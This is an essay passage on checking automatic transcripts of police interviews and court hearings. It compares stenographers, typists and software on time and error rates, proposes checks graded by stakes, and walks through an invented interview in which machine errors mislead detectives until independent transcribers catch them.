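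NCRA, the American court reporters' association, prefers stenographers to recordings. It argues that a stenographer who was present can certify what was said and guarantee who has handled the record. It describes a lawyer who lost a domestic violence case because a digital recording of remote testimony was missing 55 pages' worth. NCRA's members have jobs at stake, and an appeal court that has only a stenographer's transcript can't listen to the disputed words. Its practical advice is still sound. A court that relies on recordings needs well-placed microphones, judges who remind people to speak clearly, and a staff member who monitors the sound.

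Court administrators answer that they can't find enough reporters. Los Angeles County offered salaries of $130,000 and signing bonuses of $50,000 and still had vacancies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No transcript, no appeal* (2024). A critic in the article blamed the court for creating the crisis, an accusation the court's executive officer called "disingenuous". Ireland's administrators allow only judges and trained staff to use their software.

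Police views are mixed. Kempshall thinks a transcript with some errors is good enough for officers to search and annotate, but that footage is always better evidence for a jury. Kenny would let each court choose between text and recording. Stephenson thought police chiefs' and training bodies would have to agree on any national standard. Meanwhile, forces have had to respond to problems as they appear. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) shows that the pause on AI-written statements had begun by 8 June.

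### Two objections

Typists and detectives also make transcription errors, and most of these steps would improve their transcripts too. A police force that tests software should therefore put its typists' work through the same test. Harrington (2024), a doctoral thesis on transcription in criminal justice, found a "huge research gap" on how human, automatic and combined methods perform, so no one can yet claim that either human or automatic transcription is safer.

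Courts still have reasons to check software transcripts differently from a typist's. A typist works without a draft that could influence what they hear, and can answer questions about the work. A faulty software setting can also repeat the same error in thousands of cases before anyone notices.

The other objection is that full checking takes up all the time that automation saves. That depends on how long it takes to type a transcript by hand. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of about a day for 30 minutes of audio, a 45-minute interview takes around 11 working hours. NCRA says an average person needs four hours for each hour of audio, or three hours for the same interview. Correcting a machine draft at the pace of Iceland's parliamentary editors would take about two and a half hours. It would therefore save either almost nine hours or half an hour, and a force should time its own staff before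 relying on either figure.

Simon Thorne, writing in Police Professional, accepts that checking every claim uses up some of the time the software saves, but thinks this may be necessary in criminal justice. Checking also leaves somebody responsible for the evidence. If it uses up most of the time saved on a task, the software may not be worth buying for that task.

### Checks graded by stakes

Not every recording needs to be checked as carefully as a disputed confession. Some police forces already limit manual transcription. Surrey Police's *Audio/Visually Recorded Interviews*, a procedure shared with Sussex, allows full word-for-word transcripts only with a manager's approval, and limits typists to work such as serious sexual offence cases with a realistic chance of a charge. Software could produce at least a rough transcript for the other cases, provided its uses stay limited.

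| Use of the text | Minimum check | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a recording | Label the text as unchecked, and never quote from it | Linked to every line |
| Notes and summaries that inform decisions | The author checks promptly, and listens to quotations and statements about risk | Kept until the chance to challenge has passed |
| Evidence or official record | Someone outside the case compares all of it with the audio | Kept until appeals are over |
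| Disputed words, confessions and indistinct audio | Two independent transcripts made without the machine version, with an expert if the audio is poor | Original and hash kept, passage played in court |

How carefully a transcript must be checked depends on its current use, because a text made for one purpose often ends up serving another. A Virginia court makes a similar distinction. It gives parties uncertified machine transcripts for information, but in a custody case between a former politician and his wife, it refused to release one to the public because of transcription errors (Reason's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial*). If a lawyer there wanted to quote such a transcript in an appeal, someone would first have to check it to a higher standard.

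### An invented police interview

Suppose police suspect a man called Adam of pushing someone down the steps outside a bar. They interview him for 45 minutes, mostly in English, but he sometimes switches to Polish. The machine transcript contains three serious errors that nobody has noticed yet.

| Time | On the recording | In the machine transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | "I didn't push him," with the end of "didn't" very faint | "I did push him." |
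| 22:10 | Six seconds of silence and a creaking chair, after "Did you want to hurt him?" | "Yeah." |
| 31:00 | "Nie chciałem, żeby upadł" ("I didn't want him to fall") | "I didn't mean to make him fall." |

At first, detectives use the transcript only to search the recording. They look for "push", find it at 14:05 and listen to the audio there. Transcription errors do no direct harm at this level of use, though anyone who reads the line before listening is already primed to hear those words.

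An officer then writes a summary for the prosecutor who will decide on a charge. The summary quotes "I did push him" and "Yeah", so the officer has to listen to both passages. The officer hears no voice at 22:10 and removes the "Yeah". At 14:05 the officer, who has read the transcript and suspects Adam, hears "did". The prosecutor approves a charge partly because of that admission.

For the trial, a typist who knows nothing about the case compares the whole transcript with the audio. At 31:00 the typist hears Polish where the transcript has English. An interpreter translates the sentence from the recording, and both languages are entered in the record. The automated English text had implied that Adam made the man fall, but Adam's own words did not imply this.

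Adam tells his solicitor that he denied the push. The solicitor asks for independent transcripts of the 20 seconds around 14:05 and gives the two transcribers only the times. One writes "didn't". The other writes "did" or "didn't" and marks the word as uncertain. Even at the rate for indistinct audio, each needs only 20 to 33 minutes for the passage, plus time for a report.

The record should now say that the word is unclear, and the jury should hear the clip through headphones without a suggested wording. The police also have to send the correction to the prosecutor, who must decide whether the remaining evidence justifies the charge.
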